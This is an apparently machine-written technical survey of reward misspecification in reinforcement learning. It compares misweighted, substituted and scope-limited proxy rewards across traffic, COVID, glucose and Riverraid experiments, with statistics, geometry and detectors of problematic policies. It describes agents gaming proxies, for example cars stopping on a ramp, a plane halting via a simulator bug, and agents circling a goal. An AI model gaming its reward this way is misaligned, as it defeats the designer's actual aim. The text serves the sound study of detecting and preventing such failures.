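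The threshold is low, since a correlation of 0.05 is enough. An experimenter who has stipulated the true reward can calculate the correlation directly and should report it, because a correlation of 0.9 is much stronger evidence that the failure could surprise a careful designer.

The correlation also depends on whose behaviour supplies the data. Pan and colleagues ran a related check on networks trained on the proxy, calculating the correlation over 30 runs of a version from the first 1 percent of training and 30 runs of the version with the highest proxy reward. Most of the rewards they tested correlated positively, even where hacking occurred, but velocity and commute time on the merging road correlated negatively. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for the same substitution when the data came from imitated human driving, which makes velocity a reasonable proxy by their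 definition.

Laidlaw and colleagues reverse the glucose rewards, making health the true reward and cost the proxy, and get the opposite failure. In the original, the agent lowers the patient's risk of low blood sugar but spends more on insulin than the avoided hospital visits are worth. In the reversed version, the agent saves on insulin, but the patient's glucose settles far outside the healthy range. Most readers would find the second failure more alarming. The first is a failure only if one accepts that cost should come before risk, which Pan and colleagues defend by describing a patient who cannot easily afford treatment.

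### Choosing what to vary

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the neural networks. Their agents have an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates future reward and helps train the actor. They changed the width and depth of both networks together, so the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) ranged over two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment.

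The range of agents tested should start with ones too weak to find the exploit. For the velocity proxy, Pan and colleagues' example of acceptable behaviour came from a network with one hidden layer of four units. By contrast, Laidlaw and colleagues used a single large network for traffic, with four layers of 512 units. They were testing ways to prevent reward hacking, so they tuned the training settings to make sure it would occur without prevention. Their experiments are well suited to comparing remedies, but they can't show how often reward hacking would occur with the same proxy in ordinary training.

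Pan and colleagues also varied three other things, each in one environment:

- Training steps, in Riverraid. This is the cheapest option, because the experimenter can save the policy at many points in a single run.
- Action resolution, in traffic. They rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a number ε, so a larger ε gives coarser control. With ε = 1, the agent can accelerate by 0 or 1 but not by 0.4.
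- Observation quality, in the COVID environment. They raised the rate of random testing, which gives the agent a better picture of the epidemic.

The last of these could change more than the agent's information. If simulated people isolate after a positive test, more testing also slows the epidemic, which may change the true reward. A cleaner method would leave the simulation unchanged and add noise to the agent's observations.

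### Training and scoring

Pan and colleagues used different algorithms in different environments. For traffic and COVID they used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how far the policy can move in one update. For glucose they used SAC (soft actor-critic), which rewards the agent for keeping some randomness in its actions as well as for doing the task. For Riverraid they used IMPALA, in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their experience to a central learner. The choice of algorithm can affect which exploits an agent finds, which is another reason to be cautious when comparing a glucose proxy with a traffic one. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their glucose agents with PPO, so their version differs from the original in both algorithm and rewards.

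After training, the experimenter runs the policy several times and averages the true reward. Pan and colleagues averaged over 5 runs in the traffic environment and 32 in the COVID environment for a collection of policies that they later used to test detectors of reward hacking. If individual runs vary equally, the average of 5 runs is about two and a half times as uncertain as the average of 32.

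The proxy and the true reward have different units, so the gap between the two scores means little by itself. A more useful scale compares true rewards only:

score = (J(π) − J(base)) / (J(true) − J(base))

J(π) is the true reward of the policy under test, J(base) that of the base policy, and J(true) that of an agent trained on the true reward. A policy that scores 0 does as well as the base policy, one that scores 1 does as well as the agent trained on the true reward, and a negative score is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. In their pandemic experiment, the base policy earned a true reward of −12.26, an agent trained on the true reward earned −2.65, and an agent trained on the proxy earned −29.57. The agent trained on the proxy therefore scores about −1.8, which means its loss relative to the base policy was almost twice the gain from training on the true reward.

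### Errors in design

The first error to avoid is changing two things at once, as the scope proxy in the traffic environment does. One extra proxy would separate the change of measure from the change of area:

| | All roads | Near the merge only |
|---|---|---|
| Commute time | True reward | Missing from the nine |
| Velocity | Ontological proxy | Scope proxy |

With all four rewards, an experimenter could see what happens when only the measure changes, when only the area changes, and when both change. Without the missing reward, a failure of the scope proxy might have nothing to do with its scope.

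Training settings can cause the same problem. Where they could, Pan and colleagues took their settings from the original code for each environment, except for network size and the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network. If an experimenter adjusts the learning rate for each network size, a change in behaviour could come from the size or the learning rate. But a single learning rate can suit some sizes better than others. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the experiment at a few learning rates and check that the true reward falls at about the same network size each time.

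Another common error is to leave out agents trained on the true reward. If a large network earns less true reward than a small one, it may have exploited the proxy, or it may have trained badly, as large networks sometimes do. Pan and colleagues' protocol trains agents only on the proxy. They can partly rule out bad training by showing that the large network earned more proxy reward, which a badly trained network would not usually do. But that doesn't show how much true reward a network of that size could have earned. Agents trained on the true reward are also needed to apply Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' definition, which calls a reward misspecified if the best policy for it earns less true reward than the best policy for the true reward.

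An agent trained on the true reward gives an estimate of what is achievable, but the estimate can be too low. Laidlaw and colleagues trained such an agent in the tomato-watering gridworld, and it scored 8.54. An agent they trained on the proxy, with a penalty for straying from the base policy, scored 9.17. They left this comparison out of their language-model experiment because they found that agents could hack the "true" reward too.

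The third error is to train too few sizes of network, or too few networks of each size. If a network with a thousand parameters earns a true reward of 80 and one with a million earns 20, the reward may have fallen steadily in between or collapsed at a single point, and the experimenter needs several intermediate sizes to tell which. Pan and colleagues had between 10 and 23 policies for each of the five traffic and COVID proxies in their detection benchmark, after leaving out policies whose behaviour was hard to classify.

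Averages can also hide a collapse. Training starts from random numbers, so two networks of the same size can learn different behaviour. For example, an experiment might train five networks at each of four sizes, with a network earning 80 if it behaves well and 20 if it has found the exploit. If the number of networks that find the exploit rises with size from zero to one, three and then five, the averages are 80, 68, 44 and 20. That looks like gradual degradation, although every network earned either 80 or 20. Laidlaw and colleagues trained five networks in each condition and reported the median with the standard deviation, which gives some indication of such a split. Plotting each network as a separate point shows the split directly.

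## What each type did in the experiments

Five of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues tested lowered the true reward as the neural networks grew, and four of those five did so through a phase transition. Substituted measures did harm more often than wrong weights. Nine cases are too few to show that an experimenter can judge how dangerous a proxy is from its type, and a slightly different reading of the evidence changes some of the outcomes.

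### The nine outcomes

For each proxy, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* records whether the true reward dropped and whether the drop came with a sudden change of behaviour.

| Type | Environment | Proxy | True reward fell | Phase transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Traffic | Penalises acceleration too lightly | No | No |
| Misweighting | Traffic | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Yes | Yes |
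| Misweighting | COVID | Penalises health costs too lightly | No | No |
| Misweighting | Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too lightly | No | No |
| Ontological | Traffic | Velocity replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Ontological | COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Ontological | Riverraid | Survival with as little shooting as possible | No | No |
| Ontological | Glucose | Risk of low blood sugar replaces cost | Yes | No |
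| Scope | Traffic | Velocity, monitored only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

One of the four misweighted proxies lowered the true reward, as did three of the four ontological proxies and the only scope proxy. In four of these five cases, the decline came through a sudden transition. The only evidence here of a gradual decline as networks grew comes from the fifth case, the ontological proxy in Glucose.

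The outcomes differ between environments as well as between types. Three of the four traffic proxies did harm, and neither Riverraid proxy did. The COVID pair comes closest to a fair comparison of types, since both proxies replace the same true reward in the same simulator. Ignoring political cost did harm, while giving health too little weight did not. But the two proxies differ both in which concern is wrong and in whether it is omitted or underweighted, and either difference could explain the result.

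### What the agents did

Pan and colleagues describe the behaviour of agents trained on the four ontological proxies. For the lane-change and scope proxies, they report a transition but do not describe how the agent drove before and after it.

The clearest failure of the nine is on the merging road. The goal is shorter commutes, but large networks stop the agent's cars on the ramp, so those cars never arrive.

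In the COVID environment, the larger network tightens restrictions much earlier than the smaller one, which keeps both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The loss in true reward comes from the political term. Pan and colleagues argue that strict rules without visible signs of infection could provoke unrest. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would prefer the larger network's policy, so it counts as a failure only because the true reward includes politics.

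The glucose agents fail less severely. Larger networks make the patient safer, but the extra insulin costs more than the hospital visits it prevents. The break-even point is about 4,219 extra units of insulin for each visit avoided. A plan that added 4 units a day would take almost three years to use that much, so it would lower the true reward only if it prevented fewer than one emergency visit in that time.

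In Riverraid, the "pacifist" proxy, which penalizes shooting, was mostly harmless. Agents with more parameters steered better, shot less often and survived much longer, which let them collect points by passing checkpoints. These points more than made up for the ones they lost by shooting less, so the true reward rose with network size even though the proxy clearly differs from the game score.

Some of the Riverraid agents, however, found a simulator bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the simulation keeps running. The agent then earns a high reward for surviving without shooting, even though the plane passes no checkpoints.

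### Outcomes that could go the other way

The bug fits the definition of reward hacking, because the agents gained proxy reward through behaviour that earns little or no true reward. Pan and colleagues still mark the proxy as harmless, presumably because the general trend with network size was good, but it would be a problem for a designer who had to deploy one of the stationary agents.

The other Riverraid proxy penalises jerky movement too lightly, and the summary of the nine outcomes lists it as harmless. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, and then the true reward fell. The results probably differ because the summary covers changes in network size, while this test varied training time. If so, one of the four misweighted proxies did harm as networks grew, and two did harm when some form of optimization power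 increased.

When Pan and colleagues gave the traffic agent finer control over acceleration, the true reward fell but the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. In the COVID environment, increasing the amount of random testing for infection slightly lowered the true reward, again with little change in the proxy. Neither result is reward hacking in the strict sense, because the agents gained no proxy reward. A more capable agent may have moved among policies with similar proxy rewards and ended up with one that had a lower true reward.

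The policies that Pan and colleagues collected to test detectors also seem to conflict with the summary, which lists only one of the two misweighted traffic proxies as harmful. The collection includes one misweighted proxy on the merging road, where they labelled 7 of 10 policies problematic, and one on the bottleneck road, where they labelled 9 of 12 problematic. The merging-road set probably uses the acceleration proxy, because lane changes matter more on the bottleneck road, which narrows from four lanes to one. But if the two roads use different proxies, both proxies led to mostly problematic policies, which conflicts with the summary whichever road each was used on.

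The labels explain much of this. One of the researchers labelled each policy by comparing its true reward with that of the other policies, so "problematic" means worse than other policies in the same set. Suppose ten networks, in order of size, earn true rewards of 60, 85, 61, 58, 84, 62, 59, 86, 60 and 61. Seven of them fall well below the best three and could reasonably count as problematic, but the true reward does not decline with size. The sizes of the trusted networks, which serve as examples of acceptable behaviour, are consistent with a pattern like this. In the two misweighting sets, the trusted networks have two layers of 96 and 64 units, so acceptable driving was evidently still possible at a moderate size with wrong weights. In the other three sets, the trusted networks are much smaller, with at most two layers of 16.

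The labels therefore can't show that the acceleration proxy caused reward hacking. But according to the labels, many agents trained on misweighted proxies got much less true reward than others trained on the same proxy, which a "No" in the summary leaves out.

### How much the counts show

Fisher's exact test gives a rough idea of whether misweighting did less harm than the other two types, or whether the difference could be luck. Suppose type made no difference, and the five harmful outcomes fell at random among the nine proxies. There are 126 ways to choose which four proxies are the misweighted ones. In 20 of these, exactly one of the four is harmful, as in the actual results. Two other splits are even less likely: none of the four is harmful in 1 way, and all four are harmful in 5. The two-sided p-value adds these up:

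p = (20 + 1 + 5)/126 ≈ 0.21

A split at least this unusual would arise by chance about one time in five. For phase transitions, where the split is 1 of 4 against 3 of 5, the same calculation gives a probability of 66/126, or about 0.52. The test has little power with so few cases. With five of the nine proxies harmful, the p-value could have fallen below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if none or all of the misweighted proxies had done harm.

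The disputed outcomes add to the problem. The table below repeats the test for harm under different readings, including one that treats a proxy with no political term as misweighted.

| Reading of the results | Misweighted proxies that did harm | Other proxies that did harm | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 0.21 |
| Count the Riverraid bug as harm | 1 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 0.048 |
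| Count the fall with longer Riverraid training as harm | 2 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 0.52 |
| Count both | 2 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 0.17 |
| As published, with the COVID omission moved to misweighting | 2 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 0.52 |

A single judgement about one Atari game can change the result from not significant to nominally significant, and another judgement can move it most of the way to no difference. None of these p-values is reliable evidence for ranking the types.

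The evidence that restricted scope does harm is even weaker, because it comes from a single experiment. If only one scope error in ten did harm, one experiment would still have a one in ten chance of showing it. That experiment also replaced commute time with velocity, which did harm on its own in the same environment, so the restricted scope may not have caused the harm.

Even with more than nine proxies, the counts wouldn't estimate how often each type fails in practice, because Pan and colleagues constructed the proxies themselves instead of sampling them from rewards that designers had used. A failure rate for misweighting would also be hard to interpret, because the experimenter decides how far to lower the weight. A low count doesn't mean that wrong weights are a mild type of error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows in theory that even a small misplaced reward can make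 the worst behaviour optimal.

Recording only whether an agent gamed a proxy also leaves out how many exploits the proxy allows. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent trained only on the proxy reward found two separate ways to game it.

### Correlations and detectors

In the 30 runs of each policy that Pan and colleagues checked, the proxy and true rewards were usually still strongly correlated after training, even where hacking occurred, though the correlation was weaker than early on. The only negative correlation, for velocity on the merging road, came with some of the worst hacking, and the pairs of rewards with very high correlations showed no hacking.

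It may seem odd that two rewards can rise and fall together while an agent gains one at the expense of the other. The reason is that these correlations compare different runs of the same policy, while reward hacking involves a change from one policy to another. Take two invented policies with three runs each:

| | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10, 11, 12 | 50, 52, 54 |
| Policy B | 20, 21, 22 | 20, 22, 24 |

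Within each policy the correlation is perfect, because a run with more proxy reward always has more true reward. But training on the proxy would replace policy A with policy B, which raises the proxy reward by 10 and lowers the true reward by 30. An experimenter who measured only policy A would have no warning of the drop. A high correlation is reassuring only to the extent that the measured runs include the kind of behaviour training will produce.

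Pan and colleagues also tested whether a detector could pick out problematic policies without seeing the true reward. Their detectors measure how far a policy's choice of actions differs from that of a trusted policy at points throughout a run, and take either the average or the range of those distances. The score is the probability that a detector ranks a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. The two detectors based on averages scored 81 and 89 percent on the two misweighted proxies, 75 percent on the scope proxy, and only 45 to 60 percent on the two ontological ones. The detector based on the range scored 71 and 88 percent on the ontological proxies but only 57 percent on the scope proxy. This could mean that substituted measures lead to brief but large departures from normal behaviour, such as an early lockdown,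 which an average would dilute, but the samples are too small to tell. With 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies, the score of 81 percent means that the detector ranked 17 of 21 pairs correctly. Pan and colleagues also report the F-1 score, which combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that are flagged. For the misweighted proxy on the merging road, every detector's best F-1 score was 0.824, the same score that flagging all ten policies would give.

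### Later experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues reused three of the four environments and found much larger losses. They started each agent as a copy of the base policy and trained it on the proxy, with nothing to keep it close to the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. The last column uses the scale on which the base policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 1.

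| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward | Score of the proxy agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 | −41 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | −1.8 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 | −18 |

The agents began with acceptable behaviour, so a bad starting point can't explain the losses. In traffic, the loss was about 41 times as large as the gain available from training on the true reward. The loss from a stopped car depends on the time limit of the run, so this figure doesn't show that traffic proxies are twenty times as dangerous as pandemic ones.

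These results confirm that two of the original proxies, velocity for commute time and the omission of political cost, can do serious harm. The glucose result is a new case because the two rewards are reversed. All three proxies are labelled ontological, so they add no evidence on wrong weights. The same study includes the tomato-watering gridworld, where training on the proxy cut the true reward from 5.86 to 2.35, but the type of that proxy is disputed. Laidlaw and colleagues used only one network size in each environment, so this comparison can't show whether any of the failures was sudden.

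*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes this group of environments as covering all three types, but its proxies for traffic and the pandemic contain only a substitution and an omission. Liu, Sun and Zheng did vary weights after training, by scoring each policy under 1,000 randomly drawn sets of weights for the terms of the true reward, at each of several levels of correlation with the proxy. The base policy had the lowest average score at every level, and the policies' scores varied more across sets of weights as the correlation fell. This tests how well a finished policy performs when the designer's priorities are uncertain. It doesn't show what an agent learns from a misweighted proxy, because the weights changed only in scoring, and the trained policies had all learned under methods meant to prevent reward hacking.

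*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence on wrong numbers. Its agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The true measure of success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. The reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 sets of these numbers, leaving out those that obviously encouraged the wrong behaviour.

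This is close to a large experiment on misweighting, since the rewards use the same four situations and differ only in how much each is worth. But the true measure gives no credit for avoiding thirst, so a reward that gives credit for it has an extra term as well as different weights.

Booth and colleagues ranked the rewards by how well agents trained on them did at the real task, then changed one training setting and ranked them again. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.04 to 0.12 when the discount factor changed and 0.11 when the learning rate changed (1 means full agreement and 0 means no relationship). One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it spent roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps without hunger during training with a discount factor of 0.8, but about 5,000 to 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99.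 For 107 of the rewards, the rankings also changed between four learning algorithms, with a correlation of at most 0.25 between any two.

These scores add up performance over the whole of training, so a low score can mean only that an agent learned slowly, not that it exploited the reward. Still, they are a reason to doubt any comparison of proxies, such as Pan and colleagues', across environments that used different algorithms. They also make incomplete reporting a serious problem. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers on autonomous driving in detail and found that only one fully specified its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run.

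Trial and error doesn't reliably correct wrong weights either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains a policy on it and revises the reward based on the results. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights, with diminishing returns. Some of the trained policies scored well on the benchmarks' own rewards but behaved badly. Of 67 learned policies, 9 earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reward on tasks such as making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, and the raters, two of the researchers, judged all 9 unnatural. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain, and adjusting the weights can't correct this if the reward has no term for painful force.

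Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to write a reward for the grid task. They checked each reward by computing its best policy directly, so an unlucky training run could not affect the result. Sixteen of the 30 rewards failed to encode the task. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, because that seemed better than being both hungry and thirsty, and the best policy for this reward was to stay at the water and drink forever. Most participants likewise rated each situation on its own, without considering what the rewards would add up to over 200 steps.

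How often the rewards failed depended heavily on the layout of the grid. With food and water in adjacent corners, 5 of the 30 rewards were faulty, but with food and water in opposite corners, 16 were. One reward gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of them and 1 for being neither. When the corners were adjacent, its best policy was to eat and drink as intended. When they were opposite, the best policy was to stay hungry, because collecting a steady 0.5 for not being thirsty earned more than making the longer trip to the food. A failure rate for misweighting therefore means little without a description of the environment.

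## Why some proxies fail suddenly and others by degrees

A proxy tends to fail suddenly when the agent has to choose between two very different ways of acting, and by degrees when the agent can move from good behaviour to bad in small steps that each raise the proxy reward. Any of the three types of misspecification can create either situation. The type has more effect on how much harm a small error can do.

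### One type, two shapes

Misweighting alone can cause either sudden or gradual failure, as two invented examples show. In both, the designer wants to minimise travel time plus w times an acceleration penalty, but the proxy's value of w is too low.

Suppose first that the agent has only two policies. Smooth driving costs 50 + 2w and rough driving costs 45 + 6w. With the true weight, w = 2, the totals are 54 and 57, so smooth driving is better. With a proxy weight of 1.5, the totals are 53 and 54, and the agent still drives smoothly. Once w falls below 1.25, the agent switches to rough driving, and the true cost jumps from 54 to 57. The proxy cost shows no matching jump, because both policies cost 52.5 at w = 1.25.

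Now suppose that the agent can choose any acceleration a, with a travel time of 36/a and a penalty of a. The cost is

36/a + wa

which is lowest at a = 6/√w. With a true weight of 1, the best acceleration is 6 and the cost is 12. As the proxy's weight falls, the true cost rises smoothly, to 12.07 at w = 0.81 and 15 at w = 0.25. Small errors do very little harm here. Near the true weight, halving the error cuts the extra cost to about a quarter.

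Coarser controls turn this smooth curve into steps, although the proxies stay the same:

| Accelerations available | True cost as w falls from 1 to 0.25 |
|---|---|
| Any | Rises smoothly from 12 to 15 |
| Multiples of 3 | 12, then 13 below w = 0.67, then 15 below w = 0.33 |
| Multiples of 6 | 12, then 15 below w = 0.5 |

The size of each jump follows from the fact that the proxy rates both policies equally at the switch. The whole difference in true cost therefore comes from the error in the weight:

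jump = (true weight − proxy weight at the switch) × (difference in acceleration penalty)

In the two-policy example, this is (2 − 1.25) × (6 − 2) = 3. A jump is large only if the weight is far off or the two policies differ a lot in the misweighted quantity. When the agent can choose any acceleration, neighbouring policies hardly differ, so no jump occurs.

### Why the best policy jumps

The same thing happens in environments with many states, because expected reward is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state:

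J(π) = Σ η(s, a) · R(s, a)

Here η(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) treats each policy's values of η as the coordinates of a point. If there are finitely many states and actions, the points for all policies fill a solid with flat sides. Its corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. A linear function on such a solid reaches its maximum at a corner, though other points may tie with it.

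Changing the reward is like tilting a cut gemstone whose highest corner represents the best policy. After a slight tilt, the same corner is usually still the highest. With more tilt, another corner draws level and then rises above it, so the best policy changes all at once.

The new corner may be close to the old one or far away. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) studies agents with several objectives, such as speed and low fuel use, and examines the policies that can't do better on one objective without doing worse on another. Neighbouring corners of this set almost always differ in the action taken in a single state. So as the weights gradually shift, the best policy usually changes one state at a time. That change could be small, such as braking slightly harder in a rare situation, or large, such as a car waiting at the end of a ramp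 instead of merging.

Even an environment with ten states and three actions has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, deterministic policies. If many of them lie close together near the optimum, a long series of tiny jumps looks like a smooth decline. With a continuous range of actions, the solid can be rounded, as in the acceleration example.

Karwowski and colleagues measure how much two rewards differ by the angle between them, after removing any part of each reward that cannot affect the ranking of policies. The angle is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies alike. They generated many small environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. In each, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. As they optimized the proxies harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of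 the experiments, and such falls were less common at small angles. In an environment with two states and two actions, where they could plot the whole process, the policy "snaps to a different endpoint" once the angle passes a critical value.

The geometry also explains why the true reward often rises first. Training starts from a random policy, inside the solid, and moves roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between this direction and the one that raises the true reward fastest is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a flat side, it must turn and follow the surface, and from there the true reward may fall.

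This leads to a rule for stopping in time. If a designer believes the angle is at most θ, training should stop once

gain in proxy reward / change in η < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward vector)

The vector's length is the fastest rate at which the proxy could rise. For θ = 30 degrees, training stops when the proxy is rising at less than half that rate, because at that point a true reward within 30 degrees of the proxy could be falling. The rule prevented every fall in true reward in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

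These results do not show how often failure is sudden. The 19.3 percent figure includes any fall after a rise, steep or shallow, and the rewards were random rather than chosen by a designer. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* lists as a research question whether true reward falls "smoothly or sharply" as the distance between two rewards grows. The geometry gives part of the answer for finite environments, where the best policy changes in steps that can be of any size.

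### A fixed reward and a stronger agent

So far the agent has always found the best policy for its proxy, and only the reward has changed. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt instead kept the proxy fixed and enlarged the network in their main experiments.

In the two-policy example, suppose the proxy's weight is 1, so smooth driving costs 52 and rough driving 51, and that rough driving takes precise timing, which a small network can't learn. The small network drives smoothly. A larger one learns the rough policy, and the true cost jumps from 54 to 57 with no change to the reward. With a proxy weight of 1.5, rough driving would not have the lower proxy cost, whatever the network's size. The exploit therefore appears only when the reward favors it and the agent has enough optimization power to find it.

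Skalse and colleagues also show that for a finite set of policies, unlike the set of all policies, there is always a useful proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward but never reverses its ranking of the policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem, requiring that the policies' visit frequencies don't all lie on one line. Such a proxy can stop being safe if the agent learns just one more policy.

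A stronger agent can also fail gradually. This could happen in the example with continuous acceleration if the proxy's weight were fixed at 0.25 and weaker agents couldn't control a car at high acceleration.

| Highest acceleration the agent can control | Proxy cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 13.6 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| 14 | 6.0 | 15.0 |

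More control helps at first, then does harm by degrees. The harm stops growing at 12, the acceleration that the proxy favours most.

The glucose experiment, in which larger networks gave more insulin, probably resembles this table. An agent can always give a little more insulin, and each extra unit slightly changes both risk and cost.

Merging is different, even though the traffic agent also sets its acceleration on a continuous scale. In the earlier example with 20 highway cars, mean velocity was 26.7 metres per second if the ramp car merged and 28.6 if it stopped. If the ramp car instead crept onto the highway at 5 metres per second and slowed the other cars to 20, mean velocity would be only 19.3. An agent that moved gradually from merging to stopping would therefore have to pass through behaviour that scores lower on the proxy than either. The agent will probably keep merging unless it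 happens to try stopping completely, so two networks of the same size may learn different policies by chance.

The COVID transition is harder to explain in this way, because an agent could presumably change its policy gradually, tightening restrictions one day earlier each time. The transition may be sudden because infections compound, so acting a few days earlier might prevent an outbreak instead of shortening it. Pan and colleagues' results don't show whether this is the reason.

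The proxy reward can leap when a stronger agent discovers an exploit, whereas changing the weight causes no jump in the best achievable proxy cost. In the phase transitions that Pan and colleagues found, the proxy reward rose rapidly at the same threshold where the true reward fell. Skalse and colleagues mention a similar leap when a simulated running robot discovered a cartwheel so much faster than its earlier gaits that it broke the simulator. An unexplained leap in proxy reward is therefore a good reason to look at what the agent is doing.

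Some forms of optimization add no new behaviour and only change how often an existing one appears. In best-of-n sampling, a system generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Suppose one output in a hundred exploits the proxy, and exploits always score highest. The chance of keeping an exploit is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 10 percent for n = 10, 63 percent for n = 100 and 95 percent for n = 300. Average true reward falls gradually, although each output is either an exploit or not.

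*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that when a method steadily shifts probability towards outputs with higher proxy reward, the average true reward, under mild conditions, either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The change can be a peak or a trough, so *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* counts four possible patterns, including an immediate decline and a decline followed by improvement. The theorem limits the number of changes in direction but not how steep a decline can be.

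### Where the type matters

Wrong weights have one advantage over the other errors: a small one can't cause a collapse, provided that every term in the reward is a cost. Scale the proxy so that each of its weights is between 1 and k times the true weight. Let π be the best policy for the proxy and π* the best for the true reward. Then

true cost of π ≤ proxy cost of π ≤ proxy cost of π* ≤ k × true cost of π*

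If one weight is 10 percent too low and the others are right, k is about 1.11, so the true cost can be at most about 11 percent above the lowest achievable cost. The actual cost is often well below the limit. In the acceleration example with w = 0.25, the limit is 48 and the actual cost is 15.

A proxy that omits a cost, or doesn't count it in some places, has no such limit, because the cost's weight there is zero and k is infinite. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same contrast between a zero weight and a small positive one in their model. A substituted measure has no limit either. For example, velocity can follow commute time closely in ordinary driving and still favour a car that never arrives.

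The argument also fails when a reward mixes gains with costs. In the stepping-stone example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a tiny change to the reward does the greatest possible harm. The agent moves between an ordinary state, a stepping stone and a goal, whose true rewards are 0, −1 and M. In the ordinary state, the agent can try at each step to reach the stepping stone, and succeeds with a small probability ε. From the stepping stone, the agent can stay or go on to the goal, which sends it back to the ordinary state.

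With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full round lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of x at the stepping stone, where the true reward is −1. Under the proxy, a full round earns (100 + x)/102 per step and staying at the stepping stone earns x, so staying is better once x exceeds 100/101, or about 0.99. The agent behaves exactly as intended when x = 0.9, but when x = 1, a hundredth of the reward for the goal, it stays at the stepping stone forever and its true reward drops from 0.97 per step to −1, the lowest possible.

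The paper proves a general version for this environment. It defines a state's value as the rewards an ideal agent could expect from there on, relative to its long-run average. If a proxy mixes any fixed share of value into the reward, then for a large enough M and a small enough ε, the best policy for the proxy stays at the stepping stone. This is possible because the agent can't return to the goal often and can remain in a promising but unrewarding state indefinitely.

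The theorem covers only the three-state example, but the paper describes similar failures elsewhere. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback stayed on the ladder's top rung, where it could keep collecting the proxy reward for being close to success. Another agent, rewarded for riding a bicycle closer to a destination, learned to circle the destination without arriving.

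Substituted measures are especially prone to this when they reward progress towards the goal and the agent can keep collecting that reward without finishing. Designers often choose such measures because success alone is too rare to learn from, as in NetHack. A learned reward can make the same substitution without anyone choosing it. The paper shows that if people prefer situations for what they lead to, a common method of learning from their choices can recover value instead of reward.

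But many substituted measures aren't stepping stones. Reducing the risk of low blood sugar is not a stage on the way to cheap treatment, and the agent that minimised that risk failed gradually. A stepping-stone error can also be an added term rather than a substitution, if the proxy keeps the reward for the goal and adds one for progress.

### Evidence from a penalty on unusual behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues compare two proxies, both labeled ontological: velocity in traffic and the cost of insulin in their reversed glucose task. They trained agents with a penalty for departing from the base policy and varied the penalty's coefficient. A weaker penalty leaves the agent freer to pursue the proxy, so the coefficient is another way to control optimization power.

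An action penalty compares only the choices that the two policies would make in each state, while a state-action penalty also compares how often they reach each state. Laidlaw and colleagues tried measuring the difference with KL divergence and with χ² divergence, and χ² penalizes large departures much more heavily.

With the state-action χ² penalty, the traffic agents' median true reward, in thousands, was −59.1, −58.2 and −54.4 at the three lowest coefficients. Doubling the coefficient once more raised it to −1.35. For glucose, successive increases in the coefficient gave −164, −127, −93, −55 and −47.5. The two highest coefficients gave −50.9 and −113.3, so too strong a penalty also lowered the true reward.

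At its lowest coefficient, the glucose sweep starts well above the −599 that agents earned with no penalty, so it could have missed a jump at smaller coefficients. The KL version covers most of that gap and also rises in stages: −577, −498, −364, −182, −101, −62 and −49.

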